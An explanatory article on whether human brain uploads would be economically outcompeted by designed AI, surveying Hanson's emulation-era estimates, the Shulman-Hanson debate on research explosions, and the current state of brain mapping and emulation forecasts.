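# Would uploaded humans be outcompeted by designed AI in the long run?

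## What does it mean for uploaded humans to be outcompeted?

An upload is a computer model of a particular person's brain that runs as a working mind. Making one would require whole brain emulation, a technology that would scan a brain, model its cells and run the model on a computer. Nobody has yet uploaded a human or any other mammal. Uploads could hold jobs, own property and copy themselves, alongside designed AI, which people build by engineering and training instead of by copying a brain. The economist Robin Hanson, who has described an economy run by uploads in more detail than anyone else, thought that it might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it. Since the late 1980s, a small group of economists, philosophers and AI researchers has studied whether designed AI would be that replacement, and what the uploads would lose if it were.

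### Copying a brain without understanding it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, divides the task into three capabilities. The first is scanning an entire brain finely enough to resolve its thinnest nerve fibres, which measure 50 nanometres or less. Present methods require a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically, cut into very thin slices and image slice by slice. The second is interpretation, in which software traces the cells from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and works out each cell's settings in a mathematical model of how cells of that type respond to signals. The third is running the whole model on a computer large enough to hold it and update it from moment to moment, with a real or virtual body attached. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) lists the same three capabilities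 as scanning, cell modelling and computing.

Uploading does not require a general theory of how brains produce thought, and this is its main attraction. Hanson explained why to the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Someone who wants to keep using an old program on a new computer can watch what the program does, guess how it works and write a new version. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. To write the emulator, they need to understand the old machine but not the program. In the case of brains, the cells are the machine. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding of the brain's higher levels is necessary in practice, since researchers have to know which data matter and how to tell whether the emulation works.

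"Emulation" here has a stricter meaning than "simulation". A system has a state x that changes according to a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Real brains are probably chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard that requires the model's error to stay below the brain's own noise.

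*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between emulating and imitating a person with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative is therefore designed AI, however closely it resembles them.

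Nobody yet knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Emulation assumes that detail below some scale, between the atom and the brain region, can be ignored, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. Most participants at the Oxford workshop placed that scale between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that emulation would require a molecular simulation and is therefore infeasible. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm and the adult fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

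The 2008 roadmap also distinguishes between whether an emulation can do a human job, whether it has conscious experience, and whether it is the same person as the original. Competition for work depends only on the first, but what would be left of humanity depends on all three. There is no agreed test for whether an emulation is conscious or is the same person.

### What separates designed AI from uploads

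An upload has a whole human psychology, including traits that no employer would choose. In the interview with Horgan, Hanson said that programmers can write a program's desires into it, while uploads would inherit theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", even where those desires no longer serve any function. The makers of designed AI start from a purpose and keep whatever helps to achieve it. The result may have little in common with a human mind. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a chapter summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), that holds even for an AI whose makers borrowed a few key insights from the brain.

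The contrast is less sharp than when Hanson first drew it, because developers now train their leading AI systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they too understand only part of what goes on inside. But they still choose the architecture and the training target and can change both in the next version, whereas someone who scans a brain copies what is already there.

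Uploads and designed AI also have much in common because both are software. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) treats reading out the state of an emulated brain and writing it into new hardware as the important steps. If the original keeps running, there are then two identical minds, which drift apart as their experiences differ. The stored state can also serve as a backup, and an upload can travel by having its state sent over a communication line. An upload can also pause, or run faster or slower than a biological brain, depending on how much hardware somebody pays for. In one case Hanson worked through, which assumes nanomechanical computers, an upload that thinks roughly 260 times faster than a human could live in a body 7 millimetres tall and use about 16 watts.

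Uploads would disrupt the economy mainly because they can be copied. A copy of a lawyer, for example, could start work without growing up or going to law school. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) estimated that an unrestricted population of uploads could double in days or less, and he made the same point about artificial intelligences. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* surveys faster hardware, copyability and self-improvement as advantages that both kinds of digital mind might have over humans. The features that would let uploads displace biological workers therefore give them no advantage over designed AI.

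### From *Mind Children* to *The Age of Em*

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) foresaw a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He also described a way for people to become machines themselves, in which a robot surgeon opens the skull of an anaesthetised patient, rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain and scans its top few millimetres. The phrase "mind children" is still used, as in the Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), which opens at a Silicon Valley dinner where, by one guest's account, the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically.

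Hanson's 1994 essay treated uploading as an economic problem. He assumed that designing intelligence from scratch would prove very hard, so uploads would come first, and asked how wages and population would then change. He reasoned that uploads willing to make copies would keep making them until pay fell close to the lowest that any capable upload would accept. This period would end when either human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost or people learned enough about the brain's organisation to modify uploads substantially. He found it "particularly hard to project beyond this point".

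Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that human-like uploads could be outcompeted even without separately designed AI. In his 2004 paper, uploads under competitive pressure outsource their arithmetic to a specialist module, then their language, then their decisions. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and lose ground to the rest. Eventually there may be no niche left for a mind organized like a human's. He concluded that only a singleton, a single decision-making order at the highest level, could control this process. His *Superintelligence* (2014) presents designed AI and whole brain emulation as alternative routes to minds far more capable than ours.

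Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the longest treatment of the upload economy. ("Em", short for emulation, is his word for an upload.) It describes trillions of uploads, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people, and ends when the economy changes again into what he described to Horgan as "something new, I know not what". He said the scenario was worth studying if it had even a one per cent chance of happening. His shorter essay of the same year considers the case where ordinary robots displace the uploads. Hanson thought this less certain than the displacement of biological humans, because uploads have more ways to improve.

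### Four ways to lose

"Outcompeted" can mean several kinds of loss, two of which Bostrom distinguished. A type of agent may lose all its resources to rivals and die out, which is the usual result in ecology. Or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of total wealth keeps shrinking. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because of what that type of agent could have done with the resources that went to others.

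Being outcompeted could mean four different things for uploads. They may lose most paid work, so that most spending on getting tasks done goes to designed AI or its owners. They may own a shrinking share of wealth. They may lose control of decisions, though not necessarily all of them. Hanson uses "dominate" to describe a world where robots do most of the work and make most of the concrete decisions, and he allows that humans might still choose high-level policy. Finally, uploads may have little influence on the design of later minds, so that whatever runs the world afterwards draws little on the human brain.

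These losses can occur separately. In Hanson's upload economy, biological humans do almost no paid work, since uploads do it more cheaply, yet most of them live in comfortable retirement on investments in that economy. "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer," he wrote in 1994, though he added that people must first hold their wealth in something other than their own ability to earn. Retired humans can also grow richer while their share of total wealth falls. In an invented example, they start with half of all wealth, total wealth doubles ten times, and they spend a tenth of their holdings during each doubling, so that their holdings grow 1.8-fold each time instead of twofold. They end up about 357 times richer, but their share falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent.

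Uploads that lost their jobs to designed AI could be in the same position if their investments paid for the hardware they ran on and nobody took those investments away. Bostrom doubted that the less productive side could protect its property forever. Uploads might also keep a veto over policy while owning very little. Or they might die out but leave a large legacy, if engineers kept using pieces of emulated brains in later machines.

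### Three orders of arrival

If uploads arrive before designed AI, they replace biological workers and begin an emulation era, in which uploads do most of the paid work. Designed AI then has to compete with uploads that already hold the jobs and much of the capital, and the question is how long uploads can keep that position. Hanson expected uploads to come first. Experienced AI researchers had told him that their own subfields had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. He inferred that designed AI would need two to four centuries, against roughly one century for uploads. AI has since progressed much faster than those answers implied, and few people would now defend his estimate for designed AI.

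Designed AI may instead come first. In *Digital People FAQ*, the writer Holden Karnofsky says neuroscience is nowhere near ready for uploading, but he thinks advanced AI could speed up research so much that uploads follow within decades. They would then enter an economy in which machines already did the work, so they would have no dominant position to lose, at least in the labour market. Their wealth and influence would depend on arrangements others had made before the uploads existed.

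Uploads and designed AI might also arrive at about the same time, since partial results from brain emulation are useful to AI engineers, as Sandberg and Bostrom noted in their roadmap. Neither kind of mind would then have long to establish itself alone. Uploads could begin adding designed modules to themselves almost at once, which would blur the line between the competitors, much as in Bostrom's story of the outsourcers. Whether uploads would be outcompeted, and in which of the four senses, therefore depends on the order in which the two arrive.

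Within any one order, the outcome also depends on how much an upload costs to run and copy compared with a designed system that does the same job, and on whether customers specifically want human minds for some work. It also matters how far anyone can improve an emulated brain before it stops being human, how selection among copies changes the values of those that remain, and whether a mind that adds designed parts keeps its human ones. Other factors are whether uploads can build designed AI that reliably serves their aims, or agree among themselves not to build it, and whether the law protects the property of minds that no longer earn enough to support themselves.

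## How long did Hanson expect an emulation era to last?

Hanson expected the emulation era to last a year or two of calendar time, and he reached estimates of about that length in two separate ways. First, he extended the pattern of past economic eras, without assuming anything about designed AI. Second, he estimated how much work on designed AI would remain when uploads arrived and how quickly an upload economy would finish it. Both estimates assume an economy that doubles about once a month, compared with roughly every fifteen years today.

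### Why an upload economy would double every month

Factories can already make machines quickly, but more machines are of limited use without more workers to run them. The economy has therefore grown mainly through better machines, as Hanson explained in *The Age of Em*, a talk with the same title as his book. Uploads would end the shortage of workers, because a factory that made computers would in effect be making labour. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), an essay on the book, quotes Hanson's evidence on how fast such an economy could grow. Machine shops and factories today need about one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, variety and value to their own. Hanson thought that with further innovation the economy might double every "year, month, week, or day".

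Hanson argued in 1994 that wages would fall as copies multiplied. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), he said they would fall until they barely covered an upload's running cost. He thought only strong and intrusive population control, enforced worldwide, could prevent this.

An upload's running cost would be roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson's best guess for the typical worker was about 1,000 times human speed, which balanced two pressures. Faster minds notice communication delays over shorter distances. People thinking at human speed can talk to anyone on Earth without noticing a lag, but the limit falls to about 1,000 kilometres at 16 times that speed and, by the same scaling, to about 16 kilometres at 1,000 times. Slower minds would find that jobs change soon after they have trained for them. Hanson expected an upload to stay flexible enough to work for about a subjective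 century, so a suitable speed would fit roughly a century of experience into one doubling of the economy, and at 1,000 times human speed a month feels like 83 years.

### The pattern behind "a year or two"

The best-known figure comes from economic history. Hanson divides the human past into eras of steady exponential growth separated by abrupt changes. In the talk he put the doubling time at about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. The move to farming shortened the doubling time about 250-fold, and the move to industry about 67-fold. If the next change is of similar size, the new doubling time will be between three weeks and three months. Hanson's estimate of a month falls within that range.

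Hanson said past eras had each lasted a similar number of doubling times, and that twenty was about the most he would want to project for the next one. If the economy doubled every month, that era would last twenty months. His own figures also allow a shorter one. In an earlier IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that the farming economy grew for seven millennia, doubling about every 900 years. That is fewer than eight doublings, which would take about eight months at the new pace. Twenty is therefore a generous count, and the pattern rests on very few past eras.

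Hanson did not identify what would end the era in this reasoning. When an audience member asked, he mentioned designed AI as one possibility, if it became cheaper and more effective than emulation. He thought this could happen gradually. Uploads would keep writing software, as people do now, and the software would take over one task after another until the uploads lost their jobs, just as humans would have if uploads had never appeared. But his "year or two" estimate would stand even if designed AI played no part in ending the era.

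Hanson later tied the forecast less closely to uploads. *AI Risk Again*, which he wrote after the release of ChatGPT, predicts a transition of about a decade to an economy that doubles every few months or faster. The AI behind this transition might be brain emulations, he wrote, or "more alien forms". He thought another transition could plausibly follow within a year or two. If "a few months" means three, the economy would double only four to eight times in that period.

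In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson put the chance that his book would prove a useful guide at 80 per cent, far above the book's own estimate. But he considered the scenario relevant even if working uploads collected only 10 per cent of world income soon after they appeared. The 80 per cent estimate therefore does not apply to the much stronger claim that there will be an emulation era, in which uploads do most of the paid work.

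### Counting the doublings that remain

Hanson's other estimate, which does concern designed AI, starts from his premise that it would take another two to four centuries of research at past rates. That now looks far too slow. An economy that doubles every fifteen years doubles twenty times in three centuries, so if uploads arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. Hanson assumed that AI research would keep its present pace relative to innovation in other fields, so designed AI would still need those ten doublings however fast the economy grew. If the economy doubled every month, the ten doublings would take ten months.

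He considered two adjustments. AI research might gain on other fields, which would shorten the era. And some of the growth might come from sheer numbers of uploads instead of new ideas, which would lengthen it. The whole argument fits into one formula:

duration = N × T / (k × f)

N is the number of doublings of innovation still needed for designed AI, and T is the time the economy takes to double. k is the speed-up of AI research relative to innovation elsewhere, with 1 meaning no change from today, and f is the share of economic growth that comes from innovation. Each time the economy doubles, innovation in general advances by f doublings and AI research by k × f, so the economy has to double N / (k × f) times to reach designed AI.

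| Case (T = 1 month) | N | k | f | Calendar time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's starting case | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 months | about 830 years |
| AI research gains twofold on other fields | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 months | about 420 years |
| Half of growth comes from making more uploads | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 20 months | about 1,700 years |
| AI research gains a hundredfold | 10 | 100 | 1 | 3 days | about 8 years |
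| Designed AI is nearly finished when uploads arrive | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 weeks | about 42 years |

Hanson thought the first two adjustments would roughly cancel or, on balance, lengthen the era. If k were 100, the era would shrink to less than a tenth of one upload's career.

T and f are not independent, though, and this affects the estimate of how long the era would last. The main reason to expect monthly doublings is that factories could produce workers, but adding workers does not by itself add innovation. Suppose the economy doubles every month but only a twelfth of that growth comes from new ideas. Innovation then advances no faster than in an economy that doubles once a year through innovation alone, and the ten remaining doublings take ten years. Hanson had no measurement of f and used one half as an illustration. His estimate of ten months could therefore be too short, for a reason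 unconnected with AI, if the upload economy multiplied workers much faster than it improved its technology.

Hanson called ten months long because uploads would experience so much in that time. If each doubling of the economy holds a career of a century or more, ten doublings hold at least ten subjective centuries (a speed of exactly 1,000 gives slightly less), which he regarded as enough cultural and social change for a whole age. A shorter T would not alter this count as long as uploads ran correspondingly faster. Biological humans, however, would have only ten months to pass laws, move their savings or object. A claim that uploads would dominate "for a long time" can therefore be true only in the uploads' subjective time.

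### A million fast researchers

The most common objection Hanson heard from readers who found his scenario too tame was that designed AI would follow the first uploads within hours. On his figures, that would require k to be above 1,000, since ten months is about 7,300 hours. The argument for such a large k is that huge numbers of very fast uploads would do the research themselves.

*Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson 2008) describes rival companies racing to make uploads cheap, none of them much more than a year ahead of the next. Hanson expected the resulting economy to settle into a new, faster growth rate. He thought there would be many ways to reorganise and improve minds, but that people would find the easy ones first and the rest would be very hard. But he allowed that even faster growth, or final limits to growth, might follow within a few years.

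Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-run effects of AI, asked in the comments on Hanson's post when designed AI would appear. He imagined an upload that studied the field for a hundred subjective years in eight hours, then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a human. He asked whether those copies couldn't build a superhuman AI within a month, since they would also have working emulations to experiment on, which might teach them how human minds operate. Hanson answered that his scenario assumed no other form of machine intelligence, which described the post fairly but left Shulman's question unanswered.

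Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), published the same day as Hanson's post, deals with a related process, in which uploads improve the software that runs uploads. It begins at the point where an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire. From then on, computing hardware limits the project and the supply of experts no longer does. Shulman defined s as the stock of knowledge, counted in researcher-years already spent on emulation design, h as the project's hardware, and e as the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project then has h × e researchers, and its knowledge grows at the rate

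ds/dt = h × e(s)

where e depends on s because better knowledge lets the same hardware run more researchers. Those researchers add knowledge faster, which raises e again. Shulman argued that too little hardware would leave this process crawling, while ten times the amount needed for steady doubling would set off an immediate explosion. A government could supply the hardware by handing over a large part of the country's server farms, enough for many millions of copies.

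The equation supports a weaker conclusion. As long as h is fixed, adding hardware only moves the project faster along the same curve, so ten times the hardware brings it to any given level of knowledge in a tenth of the time. Whether growth speeds up or fades depends on how e responds to s. Knowledge doubles at regular intervals if e rises in proportion to s, and each doubling takes longer than the last if e rises more slowly. Shulman's reason for optimism was that a few thousand human engineers must still have been making good progress when uploads became cheap, since their progress made uploads cheap. A project also may not need explosive growth. If researcher-years simply add up, a workforce a thousand times larger gets through a decade of the original team's work in under four days.

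Hanson replied that the essay contained "a basic economic confusion". A firm that made uploads cheaply would grow rich, but other rich firms could invest in research too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was debating Hanson on how suddenly AI might advance, objected that the leading firm would get its upload researchers at cost. Hanson answered that a firm using its uploads in its own laboratory gives up the fees they could earn elsewhere, so they are no cheaper to that firm than to a customer. Shulman thought this overlooked the period when only one project knew how to make cost-effective uploads and so earned a far higher return on research spending than its rivals.

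They disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of the others. The answer matters a great deal for who ends up in control, but less for how long the era lasts, which depends on how much research gets done rather than who does it. A competitive industry with millions of cheap researchers could speed up the arrival of designed AI as much as a monopolist could.

Hanson addressed Shulman's question directly only after writing his book, when he answered an extreme version of the objection. In that scenario, a million uploads work on AI, each a hundred times as good as the average researcher and a million times as fast. Before them, only a thousand average researchers had worked on the problem at any one time. The uploads therefore do research 100 billion times as fast and make three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second.

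Hanson first answered that this team would be too expensive. A mind that runs a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the team would use the resources of a trillion human-speed workers. Suppose an economy starts with a billion human-speed uploads and gives one per cent of its labour to AI research. It would have to double about seventeen times before it could afford the team, and by Hanson's count designed AI would have arrived after ten doublings. This answer is weaker against Shulman's version, in which a million copies run at a thousandfold speed. They would cost about as much as a billion human-speed uploads, or 0.1 per cent of a population of a trillion.

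Hanson also doubted that anyone could hire a team a hundred times as good as average. Some researchers publish far more than others, but copies of them assigned to another subject when young might not have stood out there. Employers have to choose before they see the results, and expected quality varies much less than publication counts.

He then pointed out that fast uploads could also work on other problems. They would speed up every field that does not depend heavily on slow physical processes, so AI research would gain only a modest lead over the rest. This is a good argument for keeping k low. But if every field advances faster, the economy also doubles faster, unless something else holds it back. The argument therefore supports the number of doublings in the era, but not its length in months. Uploads would have to run even faster to experience ten centuries before the era ended.

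Finally, Hanson argued that each extra researcher adds less progress than the one before. He thought that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and that progress in one field often depends on progress in others. Where economists had measured it, progress seemed to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. He added that countries that spend more on research do not clearly grow faster, though he conceded that studies vary.

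The diminishing returns in the square-root rule are not enough by themselves to produce an era of many doublings. Shulman's million copies at a thousandfold speed are equivalent to a billion researchers, a million times the thousand in the objection. The square root of a million is a thousand, so AI research would advance a thousand times faster than before. If 150 years of work remained at the old pace, it would take about 55 days, compared with Hanson's ten months. For the extreme team, with its 100 billion-fold increase, the same work would take a little over four hours instead of a fraction of a second.

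Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that formal research matters little, and on the cost of a large team early in the era. The evidence that formal research matters little is thin for AI. Alexander checked the study that Hanson's book cites for weak returns to research funding and found that it related crop yields to government spending on agricultural research. He noted that private research often shows much larger effects. Testing a new crop also takes a growing season, whereas uploads could test a new program as fast as their hardware allowed, which favours the objectors. Uploads would still have to wait for chips, and large training runs might take up most of the hardware they wanted for themselves. A value of k between 2 and 10 seems easier to defend than either Hanson's figure or the thousands that "within hours" requires, and it would give an era of one to five months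 if all growth came from innovation.

Even if all of Hanson's replies are right, they only keep k small. They don't affect N, which he took to be ten based on what AI researchers had told him about their own subfields. If designed AI can already do the uploads' work at a lower cost when the first cheap upload starts running, N is zero and so is the length of the emulation era, although uploads might keep some jobs, as older technologies often do.

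## Would uploads arrive before designed AI?

An emulation era requires uploads to arrive while designed AI is still some way off. In 2016, Hanson expected this because he thought designed AI was two to four centuries away and uploads would arrive within about a century. His estimate for uploads still looks reasonable, but his estimate for designed AI looks too late, and designed AI now seems much more likely to arrive first.

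### The two-to-four-century estimate

Hanson, an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, based this estimate on informal conversations with experienced researchers. They typically told him that their own subfield had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration, and he extended that rate forward.

Hanson asked specialists about the recent past of their own subfields because he thought they knew it better than anything else. He trusted those answers more than forecasts for AI as a whole. For five decades, researchers who volunteered such forecasts had given a median of about thirty years, and the early forecasts had already failed. Researchers who answered surveys gave dates about ten years later.

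The extrapolation is the weak step because a specialist who says a field has come 5 per cent of the way has to guess how much work remains, which is what Hanson wanted to find out. He also assumed a constant pace and treated each subfield as advancing separately, which leaves out any general method that advances many subfields at once, as training large neural networks on data has done. A subfield that kept to his pace after 2012, when he wrote about these answers, would have covered only another 3.5 to 7 per cent of the way by 2026. Language models have gone much further. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), observes that they can finish a sentence as a human would and increasingly reproduce other human traits, such as voices.

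Assuming a constant rate of progress would have misled Hanson about uploads too. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and researchers have mapped roughly one cubic millimetre in the 17 years since the 2008 roadmap. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would take some 20 million years. Nobody expects it to take that long, because mapping keeps getting cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

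Hanson kept to his view for some years. In September 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, he told the research group AI Impacts that it wasn't yet useful to build up a field of people working on AI's risks, because AI was still too far away.

### What researchers have mapped, recorded and simulated

Researchers need both a wiring diagram and recordings of living neurons to set a brain model's parameters. Mapping the wiring has advanced faster than recording the neurons. Researchers have finished diagrams for the worm and the fly, and have imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish finely enough to see the synapses. They are now correcting the automatic tracing of the zebrafish images.

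Recording neural activity lags well behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's 300 neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual nerve impulses. A wiring diagram is a poor substitute for recordings. In one experiment on worms, researchers stimulated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

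The simulations are correspondingly limited. A worm model called BAAIWorm crawls in a realistic zigzag inside a simulated environment. Schons describes a 2024 fly model from Berkeley that includes the wiring of all 140,000 or so neurons. When researchers sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and the model could neither fly nor learn. Simulations of the mouse brain cover only regions of it, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons.

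A team at Fudan University has simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain contains, on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. MRI cannot show individual cells, so the team guessed the wiring from a scan of one member's brain, and it gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. The project showed that a computer could hold a network of this size, but it did not produce a model of that person's mind.

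In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly, which press reports and social media posts described as an upload. The company had attached an existing model of the fly's brain to a simulated body. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a reply to the claim, it was unclear how the brain could control that body, because the model seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *The digital sphinx*, a paper aimed at the same claim, describes connecting a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body through an artificial network and training the network until the body walked. A walking virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain, since the body can also be made to walk with a worm's wiring diagram.

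Even people close to Eon objected. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, who had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

### Why a model with fixed synapses cannot learn

A brain stores much of what it learns by changing its synapses. Some become stronger or weaker over minutes or hours, and over days and weeks new ones form and old ones disappear. Most current brain models, including BAAIWorm, leave these changes out. They calculate how activity spreads through a network that stays fixed.

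Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, while activity in the network carries information forward, but it could not form a lasting memory. A fixed model of a lawyer might follow the start of a meeting, but the next day it would know nothing about the client. A language model's connections are also fixed while people use it, but its developers can train it again on new material. In the brain, learning and working are the same physical process, so a modeller who leaves out the rules for learning has no separate training procedure to use instead. On Zanichelli and colleagues' scale, even a minimal emulation must include the growth and removal of connections.

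The rules are hard to discover because microscopes that can resolve synapses across a whole brain require dead tissue, so researchers cannot return to a synapse a day later to see how it has changed. Small errors in the rules might also matter a great deal. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, even though the brain's wiring stays largely the same. An upload with slightly wrong rules might begin as a recognisable copy and gradually turn into someone with a different mood, personality and ability to learn. Hanson's uploads, whose careers last a century, would need rules accurate enough to prevent this.

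### Dates for the two technologies

Schons, who led work on the 2025 report, gave his own estimates in an accompanying essay. He thinks researchers could accurately emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years for about $100 million. If they succeed, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

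He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, and the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50, which would push the human date as late as the 2090s. Mapping the first human brain alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices, so his total depends on prices continuing to fall. In an older simulation, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) combined assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, provided that emulation is feasible. Hanson's "roughly a century" is compatible with both estimates.

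But Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any particular person's memories or character, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Such emulations would not be uploads in Hanson's sense. Hanson's economy depends on copies of a few exceptionally productive people who already know their jobs. A generic brain would not know a job, and it could not learn one if its synapses were fixed.

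Forecasts for designed AI also differ widely, but many are much earlier. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), D. J. Binder expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks AGI is somewhat more likely than not within 20 years. Others who share his safety concerns expect it to take longer. Someone who expects designed AI only in the 2060s could still expect human emulations first, but they would have to accept a date close to Schons's optimistic one and assume that getting from a generic brain to a particular person who can learn would not take long.

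The arrival dates of uploads and designed AI are linked because AI speeds up brain research. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking the automatic tracing of a whole mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, an AI program that cuts this work by a factor of about 80. With this and other advances, Schons now sees a path to a complete mouse wiring diagram in about five years for $100 million. Faster AI progress therefore brings uploads closer, though it speeds the arrival of designed AI even more. If AI progress is slow, emulation will get much less of this help.

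Designed AI also receives far more funding. Binder estimates that annual spending is in the low tens of millions of dollars for brain emulation and hundreds of billions for AI, roughly ten thousand times as much. Emulation could arrive considerably sooner with funding on that scale, but he doubts that anyone will provide it before AGI exists.

### How soon could uploads follow superintelligence?

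Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole emulation project, because so much of it is handling tissue. Binder considers a more extreme case, in which superintelligence already exists and does all the project's thinking. He concludes that a human upload would still take at least six months, and more realistically over a year.

Binder's figures are rough. He used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the calculations and the writing, and Claude produced most of the appendices with the detailed costs. He took most of his technical evidence from the 2025 report and quotes Schons's forecast with approval, so his memo is not an independent check on either. The memo is useful mainly for its list of physical steps, which readers can judge for themselves.

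| Step | Work that takes physical time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Find the learning rules | Grow neurons, stimulate them and measure how they change | 3–12 |
| Test on a mouse | Scan a mouse brain, run the emulation and check its behaviour | 2–4 |
| Scan a human | Prepare the tissue, image it and reconstruct the brain | 2–4 |
| Total if no steps overlap | | 7–20 |

The first step is slow because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. In the best case, molecular simulations supply most of the rules and laboratories need only two batches of neurons, one to derive the remaining rules and one to test them. If the simulations are inadequate, Binder expects three or four batches and up to a year.

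The mouse comes next because scanning destroys the brain. If a team scanned a person and then found that it had failed to record some important molecule, it could not scan that brain again. A mouse emulation that behaved wrongly would reveal such a mistake before anyone scanned a person, though each correction could add weeks or months. Long-term behaviour is especially slow to test, and a careful team might want to try a monkey as well.

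Money can shorten the human scan, but only to a point. Binder calculates that a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. By the same arithmetic, finishing in four months would take about 48,000 microscopes, and finishing in two would take about 96,000. Factories would have to build them while biologists were still working on the learning rules. The tissue also needs several weeks of chemical preparation, which adding microscopes would not shorten.

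The shortest times in the table add up to seven months, so Binder must be assuming that some steps overlap to reach his six-month minimum. He also assumes that superintelligence would not find a fundamentally different way to read a brain. Binder argues that any method would have to extract petabytes of data from features about 15 nanometres across, spread through the whole brain, and that current methods for living brains are far too coarse or cannot see deep enough. He admits that he did not look hard for alternatives. A limit on what superintelligence could invent is less certain than the time neurons take to mature.

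For competition over jobs, though, the gap between designed AI and uploads could easily be longer than Binder's. He measures it from the point when AI can remove every obstacle that is not physical, but designed AI could take over most paid work well before then.

### Partial emulations may produce brain-like AI

Emulation research might also help designed AI, since AI engineers can use partial results. Some AI safety researchers argue that trying to build uploads will probably enable brain-like AI first.

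One argument that designed AI would come first is that brain research could help AI developers before it produces an upload. Researchers will not understand the whole brain at once. They may have an accurate model of how cortical neurons learn long before they can model the systems that govern sleep, emotion or attachment. That partial model would be useless as a copy of a person, but an AI developer could make it much larger and train it for some profitable task. Emulation researchers who lacked data on part of the brain would also be tempted to train an artificial network to fill the gap. Training would reward whatever made the system work, whether or not a human brain worked that way, so the system could become more capable and less human. On this view, a project could avoid helping AI developers only if it kept its work secret until it had a working upload, which seems unlikely for research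 that needs years of work by many laboratories.

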